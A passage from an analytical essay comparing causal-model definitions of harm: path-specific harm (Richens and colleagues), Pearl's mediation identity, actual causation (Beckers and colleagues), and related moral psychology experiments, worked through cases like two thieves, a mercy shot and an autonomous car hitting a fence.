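In Pearl's definition, the blocked arrows carry the values that would have held under a reference act. Here the reference is the act the agent performed, so the arrows carry the actual values. This makes the third step easier and also affects the answers, as Bob's case will show.

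The formula's utility term contains ā whichever arrows we choose, so a patient's dislike of injections is included even when the calculation is meant to cover only a path through a later complication. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's examples, where utility depends only on the outcome. We can exclude the discomfort by modelling it as a separate outcome with its own arrow.

### The two thieves, worked in full

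The robbery is a case of preemption: Alice's theft brings about Bob's loss and thereby stops a backup, Eve, from bringing it about. Let A = 1 if Alice robs Bob, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. The equations are

E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

Bob's utility is B. The actual value of A is 1, so E = 0 and B = 0. The default value of A is 0. The table shows the value of B under each choice of paths.

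| Paths that count | Alice's act, as it affects Bob | Eve's act | Bob's clubs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (What happened) | Robs | Does not rob | 0 | – |
| All | Does not rob | Robs | 0 | 0 |
| Direct path only | Does not rob | Does not rob | 1 | 1 |
| Path through Eve only | Robs | Robs | 0 | 0 |

For total harm, we set A = 0 and let Eve respond. She robs Bob, who ends up with nothing, as he actually did.

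To calculate direct harm, we block the arrow from A to E. A stays at 1 in Eve's equation, so she does not rob. In Bob's equation, A = 0 and E = 0, so B = 1 × 1 = 1. He would have had his clubs, worth 1, but he actually has none, so the direct harm is 1.

To find the harm through Eve alone, we block the arrow from A to B instead. Alice still commits the robbery, but Eve acts as if Alice had refrained, and robs too. Nothing is left for Eve to take, so the harm is 0.

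Richens and colleagues think that people who say Alice harmed Bob are referring to the direct effect of her act on him, excluding the effect of anything it led Eve to do.

A controlled direct effect would be less useful here because it depends on the value at which we fix Eve's act. If we fix it at robbing, Alice's theft makes no difference to Bob, but if we fix it at not robbing, the theft makes him lose everything. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger objects that choosing such a value is arbitrary. He instead asks about a particular change in the cause, since the model then determines what the mediator would have been without that change.

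### Why the parts need not add up

The direct harm is 1 and the harm through Eve is 0, but the total harm is 0 rather than their sum, because the paths interact. Eve's restraint benefits Bob only if Alice also leaves the clubs alone.

Suppose instead that Alice takes Bob's clubs, that Eve would have taken his bicycle if Alice had not robbed him, and that each item is worth 1 to him. Bob would have been better off by 1 if Alice had refrained and Eve had still done nothing, and worse off by 1 if both had robbed him. These differences sum to zero, which is the total effect. The direct and indirect *harms* still do not sum to the total harm, because the formula replaces the negative difference with zero. Alice does a direct harm of 1, an indirect harm of 0 and an indirect benefit of 1, and the total harm is 0.

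In the original story, even the signed differences fail to add up, but Pearl proved an identity that holds in both stories. The total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. For example, the total effect of changing from Alice robbing to Alice refraining equals the direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of changing from refraining to robbing.

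- **Total effect.** Bob has no clubs before the change and none after it, so the effect is 0.
- **Direct effect.** With Eve still not robbing, Bob goes from no clubs to clubs, an effect of 1.
- **Indirect effect of the reverse change.** Start where Alice refrains and Eve robs, so that Bob has no clubs. Leave Alice's restraint in place, but let Eve act as if Alice had robbed him. Eve stays away and Bob keeps his clubs, an effect of 1.

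So 0 = 1 − 1. The last term is the value of the protection from Eve that Alice's robbery provides, calculated as if Alice had not taken the clubs herself. That protection would have been worth a full set of clubs, the same amount that Alice took.

The direction of the change therefore matters. Definition 9 starts from Alice's robbery and measures what would be different without it. If we start from the default and add her robbery, Eve is already robbing Bob, so Alice's theft has no direct effect on him. Weinberger calls the effect of removing the act a necessary direct effect and the effect of adding it a sufficient one. A woman who took the pill and wonders what it did to her needs the necessary effect, as does Bob, because Alice did rob him. The sufficient effect is for a woman who did not take the pill and wonders what it would have done. Someone who used Pearl's formula with the default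 as the reference act would report a direct effect of zero, even though Alice robbed Bob.

In the robbery, direct harm captures a loss that total harm misses. In other cases, starting from what happened can make direct and indirect harm both miss a loss that total harm captures. Suppose a poison stops the victim's heart and also triggers the release of a second toxin, which would have killed him on its own. With the second toxin held at its actual level, he would die even if the poison did not act on his heart, so the direct harm is 0. He would also die without the second toxin if the poison still acted on his heart, so the indirect harm is 0. Yet the total harm is the loss of his life. Starting from the default produces the opposite error, which Weinberger describes as double counting. Each path would be enough to kill him, so their separate effects add up to two deaths.

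Hitchcock's story of two assassins shows that a path-specific harm or benefit can also be large but morally unimportant. Captain orders Assistant to shoot Victim. Victim hears the order and ducks, so he survives Assistant's shot. Compared with giving no order, the total harm and the total benefit are both zero. Along the path through Victim's ducking, however, the order has a large benefit, Victim's survival. Without the order he would not have ducked, and Assistant's shot, held at its actual value, would have killed him. Hitchcock reports that people disagree about whether the order caused Victim to survive, and argues that the answer doesn't matter, since Captain clearly deserves no praise. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that the order gave Victim a chance to escape a danger it had created.

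### How the choice of variables matters

Whether a path is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. The pill affects thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood. Weinberger leaves the chemical out of his model, so the path that avoids pregnancy is a single arrow. If he included it, the same biological process would appear as an indirect path.

The robbery example also depends on which variables the model includes. In a model with only Alice and Bob, Bob would lose his clubs whatever Alice does, because Eve's response would be part of the background. Alice's act would then have no effect on Bob along any path, and every harm query comparing robbing with not robbing would give zero.

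Richens and colleagues also consider a more detailed model that includes the order of events. Let A and E now stand for each thief's decision to rob Bob, and let R_A and R_E stand for whether each robbery takes place. Alice goes first. Suitable equations are

R_A = A

R_E = E × (1 − R_A)

B = (1 − R_A) × (1 − R_E)

Both thieves decide to rob Bob, so A = E = 1. Alice's robbery succeeds, Eve's never happens, and Bob loses his clubs. There is no longer an arrow from Alice's decision to Bob, because her decision affects him only through her robbery, R_A. If we define direct harm by holding every mediator at its actual value, R_A stays at 1 when we change A, so the direct harm is 0.

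Richens and colleagues block only the arrow from R_A to R_E. If A is changed to 0, Bob's equation then uses R_A = 0, but Eve's still uses R_A = 1. So R_E = 0, B = 1, and the harm is 1, as before.

| Variables in the model | Harm with every mediator held fixed | Harm along paths that avoid Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's act, Bob's clubs | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's act, Eve's act, Bob's clubs | 1 | 1 |
| Both decisions, both robberies, Bob's clubs | 0 | 1 |

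The harm along paths that avoid Eve is the same in both models that include her. What counts as "direct" changes between them, so it is safer to name the mediator whose influence we are setting aside. Alice's lawyer could argue that she did no direct harm because the robbery mediated the loss. He would be right about the direct path in the detailed model, but the question was not about that path. The first row shows a more serious problem, because leaving out a variable can remove the harm altogether, and Definition 9 does not require the model to include Eve.

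Avin and colleagues' rules for moving blocked arrows help to show which descriptions are equivalent. If every arrow leaving a variable is blocked, we can block the arrows entering it instead. Eve's robbery affects only Bob, so we can block either the arrow from Alice's robbery to Eve's or the arrow from Eve's robbery to Bob. But we cannot move the block further back to Alice's decision, because her robbery has two outgoing arrows and the one leading to Bob has to stay open. R_A is therefore a recanting witness, since it has the value "no robbery" in Bob's equation and "robbery" in Eve's.

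### Does the mixed world have to be possible?

To assess direct harm, we compare what happened to Bob with a world in which Alice does not rob him and Eve still does not rob him. Alice could not have brought about that world, because under the first equation of the simple model, Eve robs Bob whenever Alice does not. One might therefore object that the comparison contradicts the story.

Weinberger's account of path-specific effects suggests a reply. When a path is blocked, Eve simply receives the wrong information. Her equation stays the same, so she need not become more honest or lose interest in golf, and she would still rob Bob if she learned that Alice had not. Alice could easily block the path by leaving the clubs alone but letting Eve believe they were gone. Pearl gives similar business examples, in which a firm hides a decision from a competitor or bluffs a competitor into thinking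 it has made one. A manager considering such a plan needs to know what the decision would achieve without the reaction it normally provokes.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) holds that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. In one of its examples, the effect is undefined because it is unclear whether the direct effect begins before or after an intermediate variable. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) goes further and develops a theory of mediation that avoids counterfactuals combining two incompatible acts, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. It proves that this theory remains closely linked to the older one, which uses such counterfactuals, unless the model contains a recanting witness.

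In the detailed model of the robbery, Alice's decision affects both Bob and Eve through the same event, so changing her decision cannot produce the mixed world. Producing it requires separating two aspects of the robbery, Bob losing his clubs and Eve finding out about it, which can be done by adding a variable for what Eve believes. The mixed world then becomes one in which the clubs are safe but Eve believes they are gone. In a single case with known equations, an ordinary intervention can also give the same result. If a police officer stops Eve on her way to Bob's house and Alice stays at home, Bob keeps his clubs.

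Some mixed worlds have no such description. Suppose Alice, the only thief in the story, robs Bob, and the modeller includes a mediator for whether she robs him. Holding that mediator at its actual value while she refrains would require her both to rob Bob and not to rob him. The formula still returns a number, but the number does not measure harm.

To judge a past harm, it seems enough for the mixed world to be coherent. It need not be likely, or within Alice's power to bring about, because nobody is using it to predict what would have happened. But this means Bob can't conclude from a direct harm of 1 that he would have kept his clubs if Alice had stayed at home, because in the story he would have lost them a moment later.

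## Cases with the same causal model and opposite verdicts

When two thieves are after the same golf clubs, direct harm matches the ordinary verdict and total harm does not. But Richens and colleagues argue that direct harm is not the right measure in every case, using two stories in which Alice does something bad to Bob that spares him something worse.

In the first story, Bob is walking through a market with $2. Two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him, and Eve is the better thief. Alice spots Eve, moves first and steals $1. Eve had meant to take both dollars, but Bob has just noticed the theft and may be calling the police, so she can no longer rob him.

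In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, and has a clear shot at Bob but not at Eve. She shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

The same causal model describes both the market and shooting cases. Richens and colleagues hold that Alice harmed Bob in the market, but they accept the verdict of Carlson, Johansson and Risberg that she did not harm him in the shooting.

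### One model for two stories

Let E = 1 if Eve is present and A = 1 if Alice acts, whether by robbing Bob or by shooting him. Let S_A = 1 if Alice's act succeeds and S_E = 1 if Eve's does. Bob's outcome, Y, has three possible values.

| Y | In the market | In the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob keeps $2 | Bob lives |
| 1 | Bob keeps $1 | Bob dies painlessly |
| 0 | Bob keeps nothing | Eve tortures Bob to death |

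The equations are

A = E

S_A = A

S_E = E × (1 − S_A)

Y = S_A + 2 × (1 − S_A) × (1 − S_E)

(The paper's explanation of the last equation attaches the two stories to the wrong case numbers, but the equation itself fits both.)

Eve is present, so Alice acts and succeeds, Eve does nothing, and Y = 1. Bob's utility is Y, and the default is that Alice does not act. The table shows the result for each choice of paths.

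| Paths that count | S_A in Bob's equation | S_E in Bob's equation | Y | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (What happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| All | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paths that avoid Eve | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path through Eve only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To compute total harm, we set A = 0 and let the variables that depend on A change with it. Nothing stops Eve, so S_E = 1 and Y = 0 + 2 × 1 × 0 = 0. Bob would have been worse off by 1, so the harm is 0 and the benefit is 1.

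For direct harm, Richens and colleagues block the arrow from S_A to S_E. Eve still does nothing, so Y = 0 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Bob actually has 1, so the harm is 1. (Strictly, S_A is a mediator too. "Direct" here means along the paths that avoid Eve.)

Pearl's identity from the previous section connects the two results. Changing from acting to refraining has a total effect of −1 on Bob and a direct effect of 1. When Alice refrains, Eve succeeds and Y = 0. If Eve instead behaved as if Alice had acted, Y would rise to 2, so the indirect effect of the reverse change is 2. The identity then gives −1 = 1 − 2, which means that Alice's action directly lowers Y by 1 but protects Bob from a loss of 2.

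An intervention that stops Alice from firing replaces her equation, A = E, and leaves E at 1. So although Alice acts only when Eve is there, we can't infer that if Alice had not fired, Eve would have been absent and Bob would have lived.

### The argument for two queries

The argument has three premises.

1. The two stories have the same causal model, the same utilities and the same default action.
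2. Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him.
3. A harm query gives only one answer for one set of inputs.

So no single query gives the right answer in both stories. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the robbery and total harm for the shooting. They say that choosing total harm in advance would miss the harm in the robbery, and choosing direct harm in advance would wrongly attribute harm to the shooter.

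The argument is valid, and the claim that the same inputs always yield the same answer is hard to deny. But it shows only that *some* input must differ between the stories. Richens and colleagues change the paths, though one could change a different input instead.

One candidate is the default action. Changing it does not help in the current model, because Alice has only two options and her theft does no total harm compared with either. Suppose we add a third option, in which Alice shouts a warning and Bob keeps his $2. With that as the default, the theft does a total harm of 1. The shooter has no such option, since she is too far away to stop Eve, so total harm now gives both of the desired verdicts. But it also gives the strange verdict that a passer-by who could have shouted but says nothing harms Bob twice as much as Alice's theft did, because he loses $2. The repair also depends on Alice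 being able to warn Bob, yet her theft seems no less harmful if she has lost her voice.

Another candidate is the default utility, the threshold of well-being that Beckers and colleagues use. They compare Batman keeping his golf clubs with Batman not tipping a waiter, two cases with the same causal structure, and get different verdicts by setting different thresholds. They also argue that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life are disagreeing about the default. In Alice's case, a threshold of $2 makes the theft a harm. In Bob's case, if a painless death was the best he could expect, a threshold at that level makes the shot harmless. The paths stay the same throughout, but someone still has to look at each story and set the threshold by hand.

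Theories of causation face this problem even when harm isn't at issue. Beckers and colleagues describe two soldiers waiting for an officer's order to shoot. One is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. If the officer gives the order, it seems natural to say that he caused the death. It seems much less natural to say so if he withholds the order and the spy shoots, although the two versions have the same structure. A common response is to add information about what is normal or right. Beckers and colleagues mention this response but set the problem aside because it isn't specific to harm.

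### What the model leaves out

Richens and colleagues explain their verdict on the shooting by Alice's motive, which was to stop Eve from torturing Bob. The thief just wanted money. The equations do not include these motives, so one could deny that the stories have the same model and argue that the model is too simple to describe either.

The first equation does seem wrong for the thief. She was stalking Bob before she noticed Eve and would presumably have robbed him anyway, so A = 1 describes her better. A = E suits the shooter, who would not have fired if Eve had not been there. With this correction the two models differ, and the difference partly reflects Alice's motives. The results don't change, however, because calculating either kind of harm involves setting A to its default value, which deletes Alice's equation and any information it contained about her motives.

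It is less clear whether they *should* ignore it. Suppose we swap the motives. In the market, Alice is now a friend of Bob's who can scare Eve off only by staging a theft, and who then loses the dollar in the crowd. The shooter is now a hired killer who has never heard of Eve. It may seem that the killer harmed Bob and the friend did not, even though Bob loses exactly what he lost before. Suppose instead that a falling rock kills Bob painlessly just before Eve begins. A rock has no motive, so a theory that judges harm by motive would need another way to decide whether the rock harmed him.

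This supports a complaint by Beckers and colleagues, who regard harm as morally neutral and think that Richens and colleagues often confuse it with blame. They cite the mercy shot as one example. If they are right, Alice's good intentions explain why we don't blame her, but are irrelevant to whether she harmed Bob.

Consent does not separate the two stories well. Bob would probably have agreed to be shot if Alice could have asked him, but he would also have chosen losing $1 to Alice over losing $2 to Eve, and he consented to neither act. Rights don't separate the stories well either. Alice violates Bob's property rights, but Eve would have violated them more, and shooting someone without his consent seems to violate a more important right than stealing his dollar. The stories do differ in that Alice still has the dollar after the theft and can return it. This may explain why Bob has a claim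 against her, but it doesn't explain why she harmed him, since she would have harmed him just as much if she had dropped the dollar down a drain.

### Whether the numbers hide a difference

The values 2, 1 and 0 only rank the outcomes. The problem may seem to come from counting both the loss of one's life and the trivial loss of a dollar as a loss of 1.

The verdicts depend only on how the three utilities are ranked. Call them u₂, u₁ and u₀, from best to worst. Total harm is max{0, u₀ − u₁}, which is zero whenever the worst outcome is worse than the middle one. Direct harm is u₂ − u₁, which is positive whenever the best outcome is better than the middle one. Different numbers with the same ranking change the size of the direct harm, but both verdicts stay the same.

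More realistic numbers make the puzzle worse. If life is worth 100 to Bob, a painless death 10 and death by torture 0, the shot does a direct harm of 90 and the theft a direct harm of 1. So the shot, which supposedly did no harm, does much more direct harm than the theft.

The different verdicts don't seem to depend on the *ratio* between what Alice took from Bob and what she saved him from. Torture may be so much worse than a quick death that the loss of his life seems small in comparison. But if the ratio explained the verdicts, the theft should also become harmless when Eve's plans were bad enough. Suppose Bob has $100, Eve would have taken all of it, and Alice takes $1. Bob is $99 better off than he would have been without Alice, but she still seems to have harmed him by stealing his dollar.

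### Harmless or only justified

The weakest premise is that the verdicts differ. In other cases, an act that prevents something worse usually still counts as harm. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) describes a punch that breaks someone's nose. Without the punch, a baseball bat would have injured him more. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the punch benefited him, which many people would find plainly false.

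Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, give a case with only one attacker. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both eyes, though he could also have left Batman alone. They judge that he harmed Batman. Blocking a path would not help here, because there is no second villain whose response we could hold fixed, but taking "leave Batman alone" as the default gives the right result.

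If the mercy shot is like the punch and the tear gas, Alice harmed Bob when she shot him, and the case is unusual because she was right to do so. "She did not harm him" would then be a loose way of saying that she did nothing wrong. On this view, direct harm gives the correct verdict in both stories, so a second query is unnecessary. Beckers and colleagues allow for justified harm of this kind, for example when an autonomous car injures its driver to avoid a worse crash.

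If the shot was justified and the theft was not, the reason can't be just that the shot prevented a worse outcome, because the theft did too. The difference must come from something else, such as Alice's motive for robbing Bob or her failure to warn him. But it is much less surprising that justification depends on motives and alternatives than that harm does.

One can also argue that neither act harmed Bob. Carlson takes it as a platitude that people have reason to avoid what harms them. If Bob knew what Eve was planning, and that only Alice could stop her, he would have no reason to avoid Alice's bullet. Nor would he have any reason to avoid her theft, since it would leave him with $1 instead of nothing. Total harm is zero in both stories, which fits this principle. Carlson, however, uses the principle to argue against the counterfactual comparative account, which violates it in other cases.

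The reasons for calling the theft a harm and the reasons for calling the shot harmless therefore apply equally to both cases. Someone who wants opposite verdicts has to use the first set of reasons for the theft and the second for the shot.

### Two answers to one question

Richens and colleagues accept something close to this. They agree that the shot has a direct harm of 1, and say this is the relevant figure for judging whether shooting people is harmful in itself, regardless of what Eve would do. The question "Did Alice harm Bob?" is therefore ambiguous. In both stories she did him direct harm but no total harm, and people describe the stories differently because they have different questions in mind.

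If the question is ambiguous, people should be able to find both readings in each story, and with some prompting they can. Someone who tells Bob about Eve might add that he was lucky Alice got to him first. A coroner examining Bob's body would attribute his death to a gunshot wound, regardless of what Eve had planned. Neither remark is mistaken or contradicts the usual verdict on the story.

Some philosophers also think that harm has more than one sense or dimension. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott tries to bring these senses into a single scheme in which harm is always relative to a contrast. Unruh defends a view of harming with two dimensions, one of them causal. But anyone who wants there to be plain facts about harm, as Eggleston argues there are, will be dissatisfied that the verdict depends on the choice of paths as well as the default.

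Accepting the ambiguity also weakens the original argument. If the shot did Bob direct harm, then Richens and colleagues are wrong to say that using direct harm in that story would "incorrectly attribute harm to Alice". It would identify a real harm, but not the one people were asking about. The pair of cases then shows that "harm" can refer to two quantities, not that either quantity gives a false answer. It also doesn't show how to tell which quantity a question is about. Richens and colleagues infer this from the verdict they find intuitive, so the pair can't serve as independent evidence for their choice, and a rule for choosing paths would have to come from elsewhere.

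### What experiments have measured

Psychologists can test the claim that people judge harm by its causal path. Richens and colleagues cite only one study for it, Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person* (2007). That study did not measure whether people are more likely to attribute harm to an agent who causes it directly than to one who causes it as a side effect, although Richens and colleagues describe it as showing this.

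In the first experiment, Waldmann and Dieterich analysed answers from 56 students at the University of Göttingen. Each read four dilemmas in which harming a few people would save more. In one, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Some students read that a person could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. Others read that a person could throw one guest onto the bomb. The other dilemmas, about a train, a virus and a torpedo, also had two versions, one in which the action targeted the threat and one in which it targeted the people who would be harmed. The students rated whether someone should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes).

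In all four dilemmas, participants tended to favour acting when the action targeted the threat and to oppose it when the action targeted the victims. The two groups differed by 1.71 standard deviations, a very large effect. Both versions had the same number of victims, so how the harm came about affected what people thought someone should do.

The second experiment tested whether this was because people object to using victims as a *means*. Its 123 participants each read one version of the train dilemma, a choice between harming two bus passengers and harming ten.

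| What the action does | Role of the two passengers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the train onto a side track | Harmed as a side effect | 4.85 |
| Diverts the train onto a loop, where their bus stops it | Used as a means | 4.74 |
| Pushes their bus into the train's path | Used as a means | 3.73 |

Ratings were lower for pushing the bus than for either way of diverting the train, by 0.83 and 0.75 standard deviations. Ratings for the two ways of diverting the train did not differ significantly, even though only one used the passengers as a means. This was the only comparison that isolated whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Waldmann and Dieterich note that another team did find a difference using a similar looping track, and suspect this was because that team's instructions compared the victim to a heavy object.

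Waldmann and Dieterich call their explanation "intervention myopia". People focus on whatever the action targets and compare what happens to it with and without the action. When the action redirects a train, they compare ten victims with two. When it moves a bus, they compare the fate of the two passengers with and without the push, and give less weight to the ten people in the background. This resembles a path-specific comparison because people neglect some of the act's consequences. But Waldmann and Dieterich treat this neglect as a limit on attention, which would be a poor reason to think the narrower comparison is correct.

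The dilemmas in the experiments also differ from Alice's because one group suffers so that another can escape, whereas Bob is both the person Alice hurts and the person she protects. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011) is closer to Alice's case. Across five experiments, it found that people consider it more permissible to harm someone as a means if this leaves the victim no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Direct physical contact made such acts less acceptable. The first result fits the lenient verdict on the mercy shot, but the theft leaves Bob no worse off either, so the result doesn't explain why people would judge the two differently.

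Participants in one of these experiments judged what someone should do, and participants in the other judged what is permissible. Neither group was asked whether anyone was *harmed*. Treating either kind of judgment as a measure of harm would be risky, because someone may think that Alice was right to shoot Bob and also that she harmed him. Even closely related moral judgments can diverge. For example, Cushman (2008) studied how judgments of wrongness can differ from judgments of deserved punishment, depending on the harm a person causes and the harm she intends.

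Research on intentions has the same limitation. May (2014) reviews evidence that people's moral judgments respond to intentions, to whether someone acted or let something happen, and to how personal the harm was. He suggests that many of these factors affect how involved the agent seems in bringing about the outcome, and finds it unclear whether people follow a traditional rule about means and side effects. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people consider a wrongdoer's intentions only when this seems worth the effort and the social risk. For example, people give more weight to signs that an act was unintentional when the wrongdoer is a relative than when he is a stranger. If judgments of harm work the same way, the verdict on the mercy shot could depend on who is judging Alice.

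Cushman and Young (2011) ask whether patterns in moral judgment come from specifically moral principles or from ordinary thinking about causes and minds. If people see the theft and the shot as causally different before judging them morally, that would support the view of Richens and colleagues that people have different causal questions in mind. If the difference appears only when people make moral judgments, the charge of confusing harm with blame becomes more plausible.

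Few studies measure judgments of harm itself, so there is not yet enough evidence to choose between these explanations. A direct test would vary Alice's motive separately from what she does to Bob. Participants would answer separate questions about whether she harmed him, whether he was better off because of her, and whether she acted wrongly. Each participant should read only one story, since Waldmann and Dieterich found in pilot work that people who saw both versions of a dilemma carried their judgment of one over to the other. If people said that the well-meaning shooter harmed Bob but did nothing wrong, the claim that the verdicts differ would lose its support. If they called the hired killer's shot harmful and the rescuer's harmless, their idea of harm would depend on motive, and neither total nor direct harm would capture it.

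## One formula based on actual causation

Richens and colleagues decide case by case which of an act's effects to count. Beckers and colleagues use a single test that doesn't require choosing causal paths. They ask whether the act was an actual cause of the outcome, and whether the outcome was bad enough to count as harm. The test also covers events that aren't anyone's act, such as a heart attack or a forest fire.

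### Actual causation

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Alice's theft was not a but-for cause of Bob's loss, because Eve would have robbed him anyway. Theories of actual causation are meant to explain why Alice's theft still caused the loss. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's 2015 definition, which modifies an earlier one by Halpern and Pearl.

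Halpern repeats the but-for test while holding some other variables at the values they actually had. Those variables are the contingency. In the version for harm, an act x rather than an alternative x′ is an actual cause of an outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** Both x and o actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a contingency such that changing the act to x′, while the contingency keeps its actual values, changes the outcome to o′.
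- **AC3.** No smaller part of x satisfies the first two conditions.

An empty contingency gives the ordinary but-for test. In the two-thieves example, the contingency is Eve's act. If Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still does nothing, Bob keeps them, so Alice's theft is an actual cause of his loss.

AC3 matters when the candidate cause combines several events. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forest fire with two possible causes, such as lightning and an arsonist. If both were needed, each is an actual cause. If either would have been enough, only the two together are an actual cause.

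This has an awkward consequence for harm when two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant and each wound would have killed him. Neither shot is an actual cause of his death, so by this definition neither gunman harmed him, although the two shots together did. Choosing paths would not help, because the second bullet doesn't depend on the first.

Other definitions of actual causation exist, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that a universal mathematical definition has been hard to find. Some authors it cites would rather accept several definitions than keep looking for one. Beckers and colleagues think most of their account would work with a different definition, but its results in hard cases could change.

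### Three conditions for harm

The definition of harm adds an outcome variable, a utility for each outcome and a default utility d. An act x harms someone if the first two of these conditions hold, and *strictly* harms her if all three do:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome o is below d.
- **H2.** For some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, x rather than x′ is an actual cause of o rather than o′.
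- **H3.** The outcome that would simply have followed from x′, with no contingency, is at least as good as o.

H2 is close to an account of harm that the philosopher Bontly proposed in 2016, but it replaces the everyday word "cause" with a formal definition of causation. H1 is new and separates harms from failures to benefit. For example, if Bob had no reason to expect golf clubs, having none is no worse than the default, so Alice does not harm him by keeping hers.

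H1 would not be enough by itself, as another of their examples shows. Barney has a painful disease and takes pill A on Monday, which partly cures him. Pill B on Tuesday would have completed the cure, but he takes B only if he has skipped A, and B does nothing on its own. Barney ends up below full health, and pill A caused his condition. But without pill A he would not have been cured at all, so H2 fails and taking it did not harm him. (Skipping pill B did harm him, if full health is the default, because adding it to pill A would have cured him.)

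H2 allows any alternative act, so the modeller doesn't have to pick a default action but still has to decide which acts were possible. In a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If Veronica's only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue did not harm Betty. It did harm her if Veronica could also have rescued her without injuring her and the default is for Betty to be alive and uninjured. Beckers and colleagues think a lower default is equally defensible, since a drowning person mainly wants to get out alive.

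### The heart attack before the cannonball

In Bradley's example, Batman has a fatal heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Let H = 1 if he has the heart attack and C = 1 if the cannonball hits him. Let S = 1 if the heart attack kills him, K = 1 if the cannonball kills him and D = 1 if he dies. The equations are

S = H

K = C × (1 − S)

D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1, and otherwise D = 0.

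In the actual case, H = C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we change H to 0, the cannonball hits a living man, K becomes 1, and he still dies. The heart attack is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, and on the counterfactual comparative account it did him no harm.

If the contingency is K, holding K at 0 and setting H = 0 gives D = 0, so Batman lives. The heart attack is therefore an actual cause of his death, and H2 holds because he prefers to be alive. If the default is being alive, H1 holds too. H3 also holds, because he would have died without the heart attack, and that outcome is no worse than what happened. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

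This result depends on including S and K in the model. Suppose we used only H, C and D, with Batman dying if H = 1 or C = 1. The cannonball hits him whether or not he has a heart attack, so removing the heart attack never saves him, whatever we hold fixed. Under the same definition, the heart attack would then do no harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that the dispute cannot begin until someone has written down a causal structure.

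### The car that hits a fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead, which it is on course to hit within 8 seconds. Its designers assume a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert the driver, Bob. It steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car.

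| | Hits the fence | Hits the stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| The car does not steer away | No | Yes | 0 |
| The same, holding "does not hit the stationary car" fixed | No | No | 1 |

If the default is being unhurt, H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. The last row shows that steering into the fence is an actual cause of Bob's being injured rather than unhurt, so H2 holds and the car harmed him. But without a contingency, the alternative gives him 0, which is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was right to do so.

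Bob disagrees, claiming that he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back if the car had alerted him. If we add this option and he is right about his driving, he would have been unhurt without any contingency, so the harm was strict. The disagreement is therefore about whether Bob could have managed the manoeuvre, which the definition does not settle.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that an essentially identical case involves any harm. The theft in the market and the mercy shot also have the same equations as the fence crash. If the default is the best outcome in each story, both acts are harms but not strict harms.

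Harm and strict harm rarely differ. They can differ only if there are at least three outcomes and the alternative act leads to a worse outcome by itself but a better one under some contingency. H3 also fails to exclude some harms that one might expect it to exclude. Beckers and colleagues describe someone who must choose which of two children will live, and who values the two outcomes equally. She saves the first child. If we hold that child's survival fixed and switch her choice to the second, both live. Her choice therefore strictly harmed her, and by the same reasoning the other choice would have too.

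It seems more natural to say that whoever forced her to choose harmed her. The example also conflicts with another part of their account, which combines everything that makes up the outcome into one variable whose parts cannot be changed separately. Each child's survival seems to be part of the outcome. If so, we cannot hold it fixed, and neither choice harms her.

### How much harm

For the amount of harm, *Quantifying Harm* gives this rule for each alternative outcome o′ that satisfies the causal condition:

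harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The harm of the act is the largest value this gives across all alternatives and contingencies. If the act caused no such difference, the harm is zero. In the fence crash, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

The minimum avoids overstating harm in two ways. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The default is then 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip, leaving all $5 does no harm, because the waiter could not have done better. Leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, because the waiter had no reason to expect more than $20.

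(Richens and colleagues print the rule with a misplaced bracket, as the smaller of d and u(o′) − u(o). For the $30 case that would give 0.20 instead of 0.19.)

The threshold for benefit can differ from the threshold for harm. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift harms the child slightly, a more expensive one benefits her, and one within that range does neither. Richens and colleagues use the same default for both, so every departure from it that affects someone's utility is a harm or a benefit.

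### Why the treatments score 0.16 and 0.20

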